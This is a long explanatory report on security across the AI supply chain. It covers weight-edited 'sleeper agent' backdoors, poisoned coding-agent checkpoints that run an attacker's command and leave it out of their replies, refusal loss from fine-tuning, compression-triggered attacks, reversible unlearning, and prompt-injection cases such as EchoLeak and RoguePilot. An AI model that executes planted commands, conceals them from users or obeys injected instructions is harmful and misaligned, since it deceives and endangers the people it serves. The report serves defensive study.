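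An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to train it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons (small units of the network). The researchers chose neurons that rarely activate, so the rest of the model works as before. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes an example in which the backdoor activates at the start of 2027. From then on, the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code during an ordinary task.

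If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of including the trigger, 500 independent tests have about a 5% chance of including it at least once. If the trigger is a future date, even a million tests won't include it unless the tester changes the clock.

Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus, a backdoor technique for AI agents, in a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Microsoft recommends comparing each saved version of a model with its original before deployment and after every update. This can help reveal a backdoor because fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while this kind of backdoor makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

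Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that finding experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would work against an attacker trying to evade it. This is a fair objection. Comparing the weights directly with a trustworthy original seems safer, if the developer has one.

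### Poisoned coding agents

Latent flaws are especially dangerous in coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can use poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) to make such agents run malicious code.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the article, measures attacks through checkpoints. In its scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open model on a mixture of normal and poisoned coding sessions, then publishes the result for others to download. The attacker can't choose who downloads it or which harness they use. A harness is the program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands.

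Syros and colleagues tested two open models, three harnesses and three kinds of attack, which compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the user's system. In the attacker's best case, the model issued the planted command 96.2% of the time when the trigger was present. The trigger can be anywhere in the text the agent reads. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to find unfinished tasks in some code, and the search results contain the trigger. The agent runs the attacker's command and finishes the search, but its reply mentions only the search.

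Fine-tuning on poisoned sessions made the models worse at coding, so ordinary evaluation might at first give the developer a clue. But Syros and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data also lowered their scores by about five points, so a lower score doesn't prove sabotage. The attacker can also remove the clue with a second round of training that rewards successful work, after which poisoned models could score higher than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks. A developer who chose the model with the highest score could therefore choose the poisoned one.

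Even a tester who uses the right trigger might miss a backdoor, because the attacker can make it activate only in one harness and the tester may be using another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that records of the model's origin wouldn't show whether it has a backdoor either.

The 96.2% success rate is the highest reported, and it assumes that the trigger has already reached the agent. The experiments don't measure how many poisoned models are in circulation or how often an attacker could get a trigger to a victim's agent. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* also controls the whole fine-tuning process. Someone who only publishes a poisoned dataset can't add the second round of training, so the same success rate may not apply. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, though they expect it to become easier.

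### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A developer can also make a safe model less safe by accident. The tendency to refuse harmful requests is learned, and it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. If a developer fine-tunes the email assistant only on polite replies to clients, nothing in that training rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and the model then complied with many kinds of harmful request. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on a popular set of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 5% to about 32%.

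In later work published in 2025, Qi and colleagues offered an explanation. Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I can't help with that". If fine-tuning makes a different opening more likely, the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. The researchers reduced this effect by limiting how much fine-tuning could change those first tokens.

More recent experiments needed even less data. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers weakened the safeguards of 15 language models by training each on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The models also became more permissive about kinds of harm that the prompt didn't mention. The result shows that checking for large amounts of harmful training data is not enough, but it doesn't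 show how often safeguards weaken by accident, because the researchers weakened them deliberately.

Fine-tuning can also cause damage that a refusal test misses, so a developer who repeats only that test could wrongly conclude that the model is still safe. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, although it still refused most directly harmful requests. When the researchers included a trigger in the training examples, the bad answers appeared mainly in response to prompts containing it.

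### Compressed models can behave differently

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds most weights.

Rounding usually does little harm if it is not too coarse. In 2024, Hong and colleagues found that moderately compressed models kept most of their performance on trustworthiness tests, while compression to three bits often caused serious damage. A test of the original model is therefore reasonable evidence about a moderately compressed version if nobody has tampered with it.

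The evidence is much weaker if the model comes from an attacker. Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different originals produce the same compressed model. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well until a user compresses it. In their experiments, the compressed models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen or refused harmless requests.

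That attack worked on fairly simple compression methods. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues extended it to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. In one result, the compressed model produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the original. A security test should therefore use the compressed file that the developer plans to deploy.

### New permissions raise the loss

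A developer can make a system far more dangerous without changing the model's weights. In the earlier example, attackers make 200 attempts a year on the accounting office and 2% succeed, which gives four successes a year. If the assistant can only draft replies, an employee might catch each bad draft at a cost of $50 in wasted time, or $200 a year. If the developer lets the assistant send mail without review, a success might expose the client list. The loss is then $50,000 per success, as before, or $200,000 a year.

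Repeating the attack test would again give a 2% success rate, but the expected loss is a thousand times higher. The number of attempts may also rise, since an assistant that can send confidential files is a better target than one that can only draft replies.

The RoguePilot flaw shows how much a model's risk depends on its access. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could hide instructions in a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request attached to a software project. If a user opened a workspace from that issue, the Copilot assistant automatically read the instructions and could leak a privileged access token, which could have let the attacker take over the project. A model that could only chat about the issue would have had no token to leak. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

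### Updates and changing inputs

A company that sells access to a hosted model can replace it at any time, and customers may notice only that some answers are different. In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. One well-known jailbreak worked on GPT-4 for 78% of harmful questions in March and 31% in June. For GPT-3.5, the rate barely changed, from 100% to 96%. When the researchers asked the questions directly, GPT-3.5 answered 2% of them in March and 8% in June. Updates can therefore make one model safer against an attack while another from the same company improves little or gets worse.

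Software updates can also invalidate a test while the software still appears to work. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that both versions still used the genuine core package, so the framework worked as usual while the malware stole passwords and keys. A developer who had tested version 1.26.0 and then installed 1.26.1 could have repeated every test of the agent's answers and got the same results.

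Changes like these can come faster than a developer can test them. If a provider updates its model six times a year, and the developer edits the instructions monthly and updates packages weekly, the system changes 70 times a year, or about once every five days. The results of a full security test that takes two weeks will usually be out of date before the test ends.

The inputs can change even if the system stays the same. The joint guidance calls this "data drift" and lists it as a risk during deployment and operation. Suppose the assistant mishandles 1% of ordinary emails and 10% of scanned attachments. If scans make up 5% of the mail, the overall failure rate is 1.45%. If clients start sending more scans and the share reaches 40%, the failure rate rises to 4.6%. An attacker could have sent a scan before the change, but it would attract less attention now that scans are common.

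### One model, four tests

In a hypothetical example, testers examine an accounting office's model at four points in its lifecycle. The office later relies on their results, although different organisations may have paid for the tests.

| Point | New test and result | What still holds from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Testers extract 12 private records | Nothing earlier to compare |
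| After fine-tuning | The model refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests | The 12 records remain a warning, though the weights have changed |
| After gaining email access | The assistant obeys 10 of 500 doctored invoices | The records and refusals, for the same weights and the original test settings |
| After a provider update | The assistant obeys 35 of the same 500 invoices | Only facts that don't depend on the model, such as a payment limit in ordinary code |

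After fine-tuning, the testers might fail to extract any of the 12 records because the model now refuses to repeat private information. The developer should still assume that the weights contain the records, since another prompt may get past the refusals. A refusal test before fine-tuning would have shown little about the finished assistant, because the model hadn't yet learned to refuse.

Email access doesn't change what the model has memorised. But the assistant now has new standing instructions and reads strangers' messages, so the 98% refusal rate may no longer apply. The test with doctored invoices provides evidence for this new setting, and its result is 2%.

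The update then raises the success rate from 2% to 7%, which increases the expected yearly loss from $200,000 to $700,000 if nothing else changes. The updated model might also refuse 496 of the 500 harmful requests, slightly more than before, so the provider could truthfully announce better refusals even though the office faced a greater risk from its mail.

The office could watch for such changes with a smaller test, sending 50 doctored invoices a day to a copy of the assistant that can't do any harm and raising an alarm if four or more succeed. At the old success rate, this would cause a false alarm about one day in 56. At the new rate, it would raise an alarm on slightly under half of days, so the office would almost certainly get one within a week. It would still need a full test to find out what had changed.

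### Deleting data doesn't make a model forget it

When the office retires the assistant, it can erase files and cancel access keys. The second LiteLLM attack shows what can happen if a company forgets to cancel a key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them. But erasing a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and any other model built on that one may also retain the data's influence.

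The surest way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost about as much as the original training. The scheme with 1,001 voting models would make this much cheaper, because the developer would retrain only the one model that had used the document. For a single large model, researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning. Most of these train the model briefly on top of its original training to make it stop reproducing the unwanted material.

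Unlearning methods often seem to hide information instead of removing it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied several of them to models that knew certain facts. They then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and asked about the others, which the models could not have worked out from the new training. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Much of the information must therefore still have been in the weights.

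Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that compression can undo unlearning too. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve general abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after compression to four bits. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and the rounding used in compression can remove the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3. A model could therefore pass a deletion test, and the developer could then restore the deleted information by compressing the model.

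Removing data before training seems to work better. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on that subject, far more than models given existing safeguards after pretraining. However, they could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt.

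The accounting office can't filter its correspondence out of a model the developer has already fine-tuned on it. It can ask the developer to delete the fine-tuned weights, including every compressed copy, and return to the version from before fine-tuning.

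## What can producers, developers and consumers each see?

The accounting office can't check whether the developer has deleted every copy of the fine-tuned weights, so it has to trust the developer. The developer relies on the producer for most of what it knows about the original model.

### Three roles

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by NIST as SP 800-218A, uses other names for the same three roles. It calls the producer an "AI model producer", the developer an "AI system producer" and the consumer an "AI system acquirer". NIST therefore uses "producer" both for companies that train models and for companies that build software around them, so a buyer reading a supplier's statement of compliance should check which role the supplier is claiming.

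One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI is both the producer and the developer of ChatGPT. A hospital is both a developer and a consumer if it downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on its own letters and builds an assistant for its doctors. It also does part of a producer's work, since Booth and colleagues count fine-tuning as model development.

The table shows what the producer, developer and consumer can each usually inspect if they are separate organisations and the producer runs the model on its own servers.

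| | Producer | Developer | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, but far too much to read | Its own fine-tuning data, and whatever the producer publishes | Only what others publish |
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Training code | Yes | No | No |
| System settings | Its own defaults | Yes | Those the product displays |
| Live inputs | Those that reach its servers, if contracts allow it to look | Usually, for its own product | Its own |
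| Access rights | No | Those the product asks for | Those it actually grants |
| Business losses | No | Complaints and legal claims | Yes, if it notices them |

The producer can examine the model but often doesn't know what people use it for. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, say they lack key information about how much their customers use the models and for what (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

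A consumer such as a hospital has to pay for the investigation and notify its patients if its records leak, but it usually can't examine the model's weights or training data. A contract can shift some of the cost to the developer, but the hospital can't learn from it how likely a leak is.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Whether a model is hosted or downloaded affects what each party can see. Suppose an attacker sends the same doctored invoice to 1,000 offices. If all of them use assistants built on one hosted model, the producer may receive 1,000 nearly identical prompts and notice the attack. It can then add a filter that protects every customer at once. If each office runs its own copy, each sees one odd invoice, and the producer sees nothing. The producer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

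A developer who downloads a model's weights can keep the same version for years, so old test results stay relevant for longer. The developer can also run a backdoor scanner or use gradients to search for adversarial examples. But an attacker can download the same weights and prepare an attack in private.

Downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data, and the training code is usually missing too. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, five release the weights of their main model, but only IBM also releases code that lets outsiders train and run it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, found that companies with open weights disclosed more on average than those with closed weights. But three of the five open-weight companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) ranked in the bottom half.

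### A hospital connects its records

A producer might test a chat model with 1,000 harmful requests and find that it answers ten. The producer could then truthfully claim that this version, without any tools, answered 1% of those requests.

A developer then builds an assistant by giving the model tools for searching documents and sending messages. To test it, the developer fills the system with invented patients and plants hidden instructions in 400 documents. The assistant obeys the instructions in 12 of them, so the developer can truthfully claim an attack success rate of 3% for those documents and that version of the assistant.

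Finally, a hospital connects the assistant to its patient records. Its IT department knows that the assistant's account can open 200,000 records, and its lawyers estimate that a leak would cost $100 per patient. The hospital can truthfully say that one successful attack could cost it up to $20 million.

A manager can multiply 1% by 3% to get a 0.03% chance that an attack works only if the two tests measured independent barriers that an attacker had to get past one after the other. But a hidden instruction to send a patient's file to a certain address looks like ordinary office work, so it may never trigger the refusals that the producer tested.

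Nobody has measured how often attacks succeed against the assistant when it has the hospital's real permissions and reads the kinds of letters the hospital receives from outside clinics. The number of attempts and the number of records a typical successful attack would expose are also unknown. The loss is $100 if an attack exposes one record and $20 million if it exposes all of them.

The hospital and the developer could fill part of this gap together. They could copy the system with its real permissions, replace the patient records with invented ones, and send in tampered referral letters. This would measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system, though the result might not hold after the next update. They could also let the assistant open only the record of the patient the doctor is currently seeing, which would limit the damage from an attack without the producer's help.

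### Relying on a vendor's word

Most buyers don't run such tests and rely on what their suppliers tell them. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten mentioned having to put "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, and 11 said the industry relied too much on good faith and assumptions. Participants felt they had no real way to verify how a supplier managed its systems, even by visiting its site.

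Certificates didn't fully reassure participants. Some saw a conflict of interest in companies paying the auditors who certify them. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence it. Employees' bonuses could also depend on getting the certificate. Participants said auditors mostly checked that documents existed and focused less on their quality.

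The interviewees also disagreed about who was responsible. Some were certain it was the AI provider, wherever its data and components came from. Others thought responsibility had become blurred because so many companies contribute to one system. Technical staff tended to talk about vulnerabilities in the whole system, while staff in marketing or business development tended to see accountability as the job of suppliers or the compliance department. The finished system will go untested if the supplier's staff assume the customer will test it and the customer's staff assume the supplier already has.

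The interviews help show how a certificate can fail, but the study is too small to show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample of 15 people, a result of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 38% to 88%, and McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks rather than at random. They also asked about trustworthy AI in general, including fairness and environmental effects, so the answers aren't only about security.

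### What producers publish

Buyers can also look at what producers tell the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, giving one point for each kind of information a company discloses about its main model. The latest edition came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

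The companies disclosed especially little about their data. On average, they earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired it and 15% for describing properties such as its size and languages. The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed various facts that matter for security.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
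| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards in the model work | 3 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row affects how much a buyer can learn from the other rows. If a model's training data included questions from a security test, the model might pass by repeating memorised answers and still fail on a new attack. Six companies also disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring model versions, which can make it hard for a developer to tell which version a test result applies to.

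The average fell from 58 in 2024, but much of that may come from changes in the scoring. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. The companies' declining cooperation is clearer evidence. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The index also measures disclosure, not security. Companies get one point for describing how they protect their model weights and one for disclosing how much water they used in training. A company could raise its score considerably without making its model any harder to attack. A hospital can use the index to see which producers are likely to answer its questions, but not which model will protect its records best.

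Buyers lack some information about what happens after a model's release. A 2026 review by the non-profit Partnership on AI examines how 13 providers share usage information and report incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A producer that published both usage and incident data could at least show the number of reported incidents for a given amount of use.

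### Should producers disclose more?

Producers have some good reasons for secrecy. Booth and colleagues explain that keeping code and data private helps prevent theft and may make it harder or slower for attackers to find vulnerabilities. A full list of the web addresses in a training set, for example, would show an attacker which expired domains to buy. Some training data also contains personal information that a producer shouldn't publish.

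Other reasons have more to do with protecting the company. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing test results on risks could make it easier for customers to sue. A producer may also lose business by disclosing. If it admits that 8% of attacks succeed, customers may move to a rival that has a less secure model but publishes nothing. Requiring all producers to publish the results of the same test would reduce this disadvantage.

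Much of the information a buyer needs would be little help to an attacker. For example, the producer can publish which version it tested, how long the testers had and what counted as a successful attack, without revealing the wording of any attack that worked.

Protecting the weights is a useful test case because secrecy seems particularly sensible there. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would secure their weights, but 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index did describe their measures, some because they were asked to for the index. Wan and colleagues argue that this level of detail reduces security little, if at all, and note that even Anthropic and Google provided it, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This is a good argument for publishing general descriptions,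 but it doesn't show that companies could safely publish the details of their defences.

A producer could also show sensitive details only to certain customers or to an independent evaluator. A hospital that couldn't see the details itself would have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. The professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed would probably want someone other than the producer to do both.

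### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. After the LiteLLM attack in March, a company with up-to-date SBOMs could have searched them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 instead of inspecting every machine.

An ordinary SBOM may leave out the model and its training data. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the software security group SAFECode, describes an AI version that includes them. The table shows its main fields and how a buyer could use them.

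| Field | Question it helps to answer | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and history of the datasets | Did the model learn from a source that later turned out to be poisoned? | Whether a source contains poison that nobody has found |
| Model's identity, architecture, training settings and licence | Does our model have a design with a known weakness? | How the model behaves under attack |
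| Libraries and frameworks | Do we use the compromised release? | Whether an attacker can reach the flawed code |
| Hashes of the files | Do we have the file that the producer released? | Whether that file was safe |

Two standards for SBOMs, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now have extensions for models and datasets. But Ngo says tools for filling in the fields automatically are still underdeveloped, which limits adoption. She recommends generating lists after data preparation, training and deployment, and after any change to the model, its data or its dependencies. Nobody could realistically do this by hand for a system that changes 70 times a year.

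Producers also leave fields empty. Ngo warns that the entry for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. If the producer hosts the model, the customer can't check the hash because the file stays on the producer's servers. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking where a model and its components came from, but they ask producers only to "consider" disclosing the origin of the training data.

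Even a complete and accurate bill of materials wouldn't measure risk. Two hospitals that buy the same assistant have identical bills of materials, even if one lets it open a single record at a time and the other lets it open all 200,000. The bill of materials also doesn't include how many people are likely to attack either hospital.

A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a flaw, when it can quickly show who has the affected component. Before that, a poisoned dataset or a hijacked package looks like any other entry. The malicious LiteLLM release in October came through the project's own release process, so an automatic tool would have listed it as a normal new version.

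### How official guidance divides the duties

Booth and colleagues leave the division of duties largely to contracts. A consumer can agree with the developer, the producer or both on who is responsible for each security practice and how each party will show that it has complied. Because it is hard to track everything that goes into a model's weights, Booth and colleagues also ask organisations to document the parts that secure development practices don't cover. A hospital could ask to see that document, which might be more informative than a list of the practices the supplier follows.

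SP 800-218A covers the work from collecting data to building a model into other software, but not deployment or operation, so its coverage ends just before the hospital connects its records. NIST published it in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still uses SP 800-218A in its newer work.

Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries gave buyers more to do in their October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains. The agencies say buyers should identify all their suppliers and subcontractors, put security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts, and make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents. They also call for bills of materials and suggest questions for vendors, such as how they make sure nobody has tampered with their training data. A small accounting office may have trouble getting answers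 from a large producer, and usually couldn't verify them.

NIST is working on more specific instructions for the organisations that run these systems. Its planned "control overlays" adapt SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures, to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI itself. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the overlay for AI development would link the catalogue to SP 800-218A.

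Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems, such as those that assess loan applications, in January 2026. It renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, but in early December the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page. The page listed no draft for assistants or agents, the uses closest to the hospital's system.

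The European Union's AI Act makes some duties legally binding. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that supplies either a general-purpose model or a finished AI system, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. McCormack and colleagues note that the provider who builds or modifies a system and puts it on the market has the main responsibility for it. Several of their interviewees were still confused about what the Act would mean for them.

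Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give developers documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations. They may still protect trade secrets, and many free open-source models are exempt. If a model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", its provider must also test it against attacks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

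High-risk AI systems will need an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, including, where relevant, measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

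An assistant that only drafts letters and looks up records might not count as high-risk. Even if it does, the Act sets no numerical limit on how often attacks may succeed, so the developer could consider a 3% success rate appropriate while the hospital or a regulator disagrees.

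## Why are AI vulnerabilities hard to identify and count?

For many attacks on AI, the people involved don't agree that there is anything to report. Some cases are clearer. A hospital and a developer may disagree about how many successful attacks are acceptable, but both would call leaked patient records a security failure. The shared system for reporting flaws in ordinary software, which dates from 1999, fits some AI vulnerabilities much better than others.

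### A name, a type, a score and a patch

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product its own number. MITRE runs it, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* explains that a flaw qualifies only if it violates a product's guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that it lets someone read, change or block something the product was supposed to protect. Hundreds of organisations, including many software makers, can assign CVE numbers, so Microsoft usually decides whether a flaw in one of its own products gets one.

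A second list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies flaws by the type of mistake that caused them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". In version 3.1, the base score has eight inputs. Four describe the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw.

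Finally, the software maker publishes a patch. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a recent example, CVE-2026-78379, in a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. The tools were supposed to get a person's approval before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could skip that step by passing a setting through another tool. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw, so users can tell from the version number whether they need to upgrade. The system works for this AI product because ordinary code enforces the approval step.

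### Where jailbreaks don't fit

A company that receives a report of a flaw normally tries to reproduce it. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work in one run and fail in the next. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and an employee tries it five times, there is a 59% chance that every attempt fails, so a company that stops after five attempts will dismiss many genuine reports. The employee would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

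It is also harder to say when an AI vulnerability has been fixed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that NIST's AI centre verified this result. A CVE record lists each version of a product as affected or unaffected, but a model that still fails in up to 1% of cases does not clearly fit either category.

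More retraining may never eliminate every vulnerability. Resilient Cyber also describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so safeguards could still defeat nearly all real attackers.

People can also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. The Fable 5 technique got the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them. Criminals would want this help, but security teams do the same work to protect their own systems, and Anthropic called the case borderline. The model has no complete specification that could settle the question.

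Companies' disclosure policies reflect this uncertainty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI risk.

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
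|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but it makes sense that companies readily accept reports of broken access rules and mostly reject reports of bad answers. Seven companies excluded some problems as expected behaviour, and five excluded some because they couldn't be reproduced. Google said it rejects jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first argument is reasonable for a chatbot that can only produce text, but it is weaker if the user's session can send money or open other people's files.

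### One technique, five models, fifteen products

If a researcher finds a wording that gets past the refusals of five models, and developers have built three products on each model, the researcher could count one vulnerability for the wording, five for the models, or fifteen for the products.

| Unit | Count at first | Count after two producers fix their models |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | 1 | 1 |
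| Model | 5 | 3 |
| Product | 15 | 9 |

Each unit is useful for a different purpose. A tester choosing which attacks to try needs a list of techniques, a producer needs to know which models to retrain, and a hospital wants to know whether the product it bought is affected. But comparing totals in different units is misleading. If one company counts techniques and another counts products, the second can look 15 times worse even though both have the same problem.

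The CVE programme largely avoids this problem for ordinary code by asking whether flaws can be fixed independently. A flaw in a shared library gets one CVE number, however many products contain the library, while the same mistake in two separately written programs gets two. By this test, the jailbreak seems to count as five vulnerabilities, because five producers have to retrain their models. But the 15 developers could also each put a filter in front of their own product, which would make 15 independent fixes. And if the products only write birthday poems, the jailbreak may violate no security guarantee, so the count could also be zero.

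The Fable 5 dispute raised the same problem. After the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and one related model, Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstrations. Some of these models may never have refused such requests, so there may have been no safeguard to bypass. Counting bypassed safeguards would then give a lower total than counting models that produce the output.

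The first report of a flaw rarely contains enough information to decide what to count as one vulnerability. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who studies threats at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says people who find a flaw in one system don't check all the other vendors that may share it. They often tell only one company. The flaw then goes on record as that company's problem, even if dozens of products have it.

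### EchoLeak

Prompt injection can get a CVE number when it violates a clear guarantee about data. The best-known case is EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, which security researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question related to the email, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It followed the instructions by putting confidential information into a web address, which the employee's browser contacted automatically.

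The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw without customers having to do anything, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. The flaw met the CVE definition, however one judges the model's behaviour, because it let an outsider without an account read private data.

Whether EchoLeak appeared in the CVE catalogue also depended on Microsoft's policy. Microsoft announced only in June 2024 that it would publish CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak might never have received a number if Aim Labs had found it two years earlier. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Aim Labs reported several attack chains, which share a single number. Counting attack methods would therefore give a higher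 total than counting CVEs.

EchoLeak was also hard to classify. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, listed it as command injection (CWE-77). The current record uses CWE-74, which covers injection in general. Prompt injection has its own class, CWE-1427, but the guidance in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* suggests that another class may fit better if the instructions come from an untrusted third party, as they did here. An analyst who searched only for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak, even though it is a well-known prompt injection.

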